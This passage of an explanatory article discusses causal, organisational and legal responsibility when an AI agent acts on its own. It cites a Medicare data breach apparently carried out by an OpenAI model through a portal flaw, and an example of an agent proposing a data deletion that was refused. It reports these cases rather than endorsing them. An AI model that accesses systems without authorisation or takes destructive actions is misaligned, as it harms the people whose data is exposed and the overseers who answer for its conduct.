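### Causal, organisational and legal responsibility

Causal responsibility is about what caused the action. In the Medicare case, the causes include the model's choices, the internet access OpenAI gave it and the flaw in the portal. Loris Degioanni, founder of the security company Sysdig, argues in Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* that an agent's autonomy always begins with tasks, credentials, tools or access that a human gave it.

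A good log, like Dana's record of the refused deletion, can show much of this sequence. It can't show why the model proposed deletion, since the model's own explanation may be wrong. To find out whether a clearer instruction would have prevented the proposal, the company would have to rerun the job with different wording.

Organisational responsibility concerns who had a duty to prevent the action, notice it or respond. A log can help if it records, with dates, the agent's owner, changes to its rules and the alerts it sent. For example, OpenAI's internal note from August shows that the security team knew about the break-in by the 12th, so ignorance can't explain the four weeks that followed. But a log can't show whether an owner had enough time, staff or authority, or whether the company chose the right person.

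A court may have to decide who is legally responsible. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer, says in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that AI agents are a poor fit for offences such as unauthorised access to data. An agent has no legal personality, so it can't have intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to attribute these to the person or company that deployed it, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when nobody directed or foresaw the action. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* describes the same problem in US law and suggests that prosecutors may turn to civil statutes instead.

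`none:scheduled` would be evidence that Dana didn't order the deletion, but it wouldn't clear her of writing careless rules or release the company from its contract with the hospital. The log might also hurt the company's defence. If it shows that Omar opened ten reports about the same dangerous proposal and changed nothing, it is evidence of what he knew.

Australia may make intent less important. The government has accepted 18 recommendations from its review of the breach, according to Information Age. One is to consider criminal law reforms, which could include an offence for a company that failed to take reasonable steps to prevent its AI model's harmful conduct. This is only a proposal, and HeadTopics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reports that OpenAI isn't expected to face penalties over the Medicare breach. The suggested offence is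 aimed at developers, so it might not cover a company like Dana's that only uses an agent. A court applying such a law would need to know which safeguards the developer had in place and how it responded to earlier warnings, and dated logs could help establish both.
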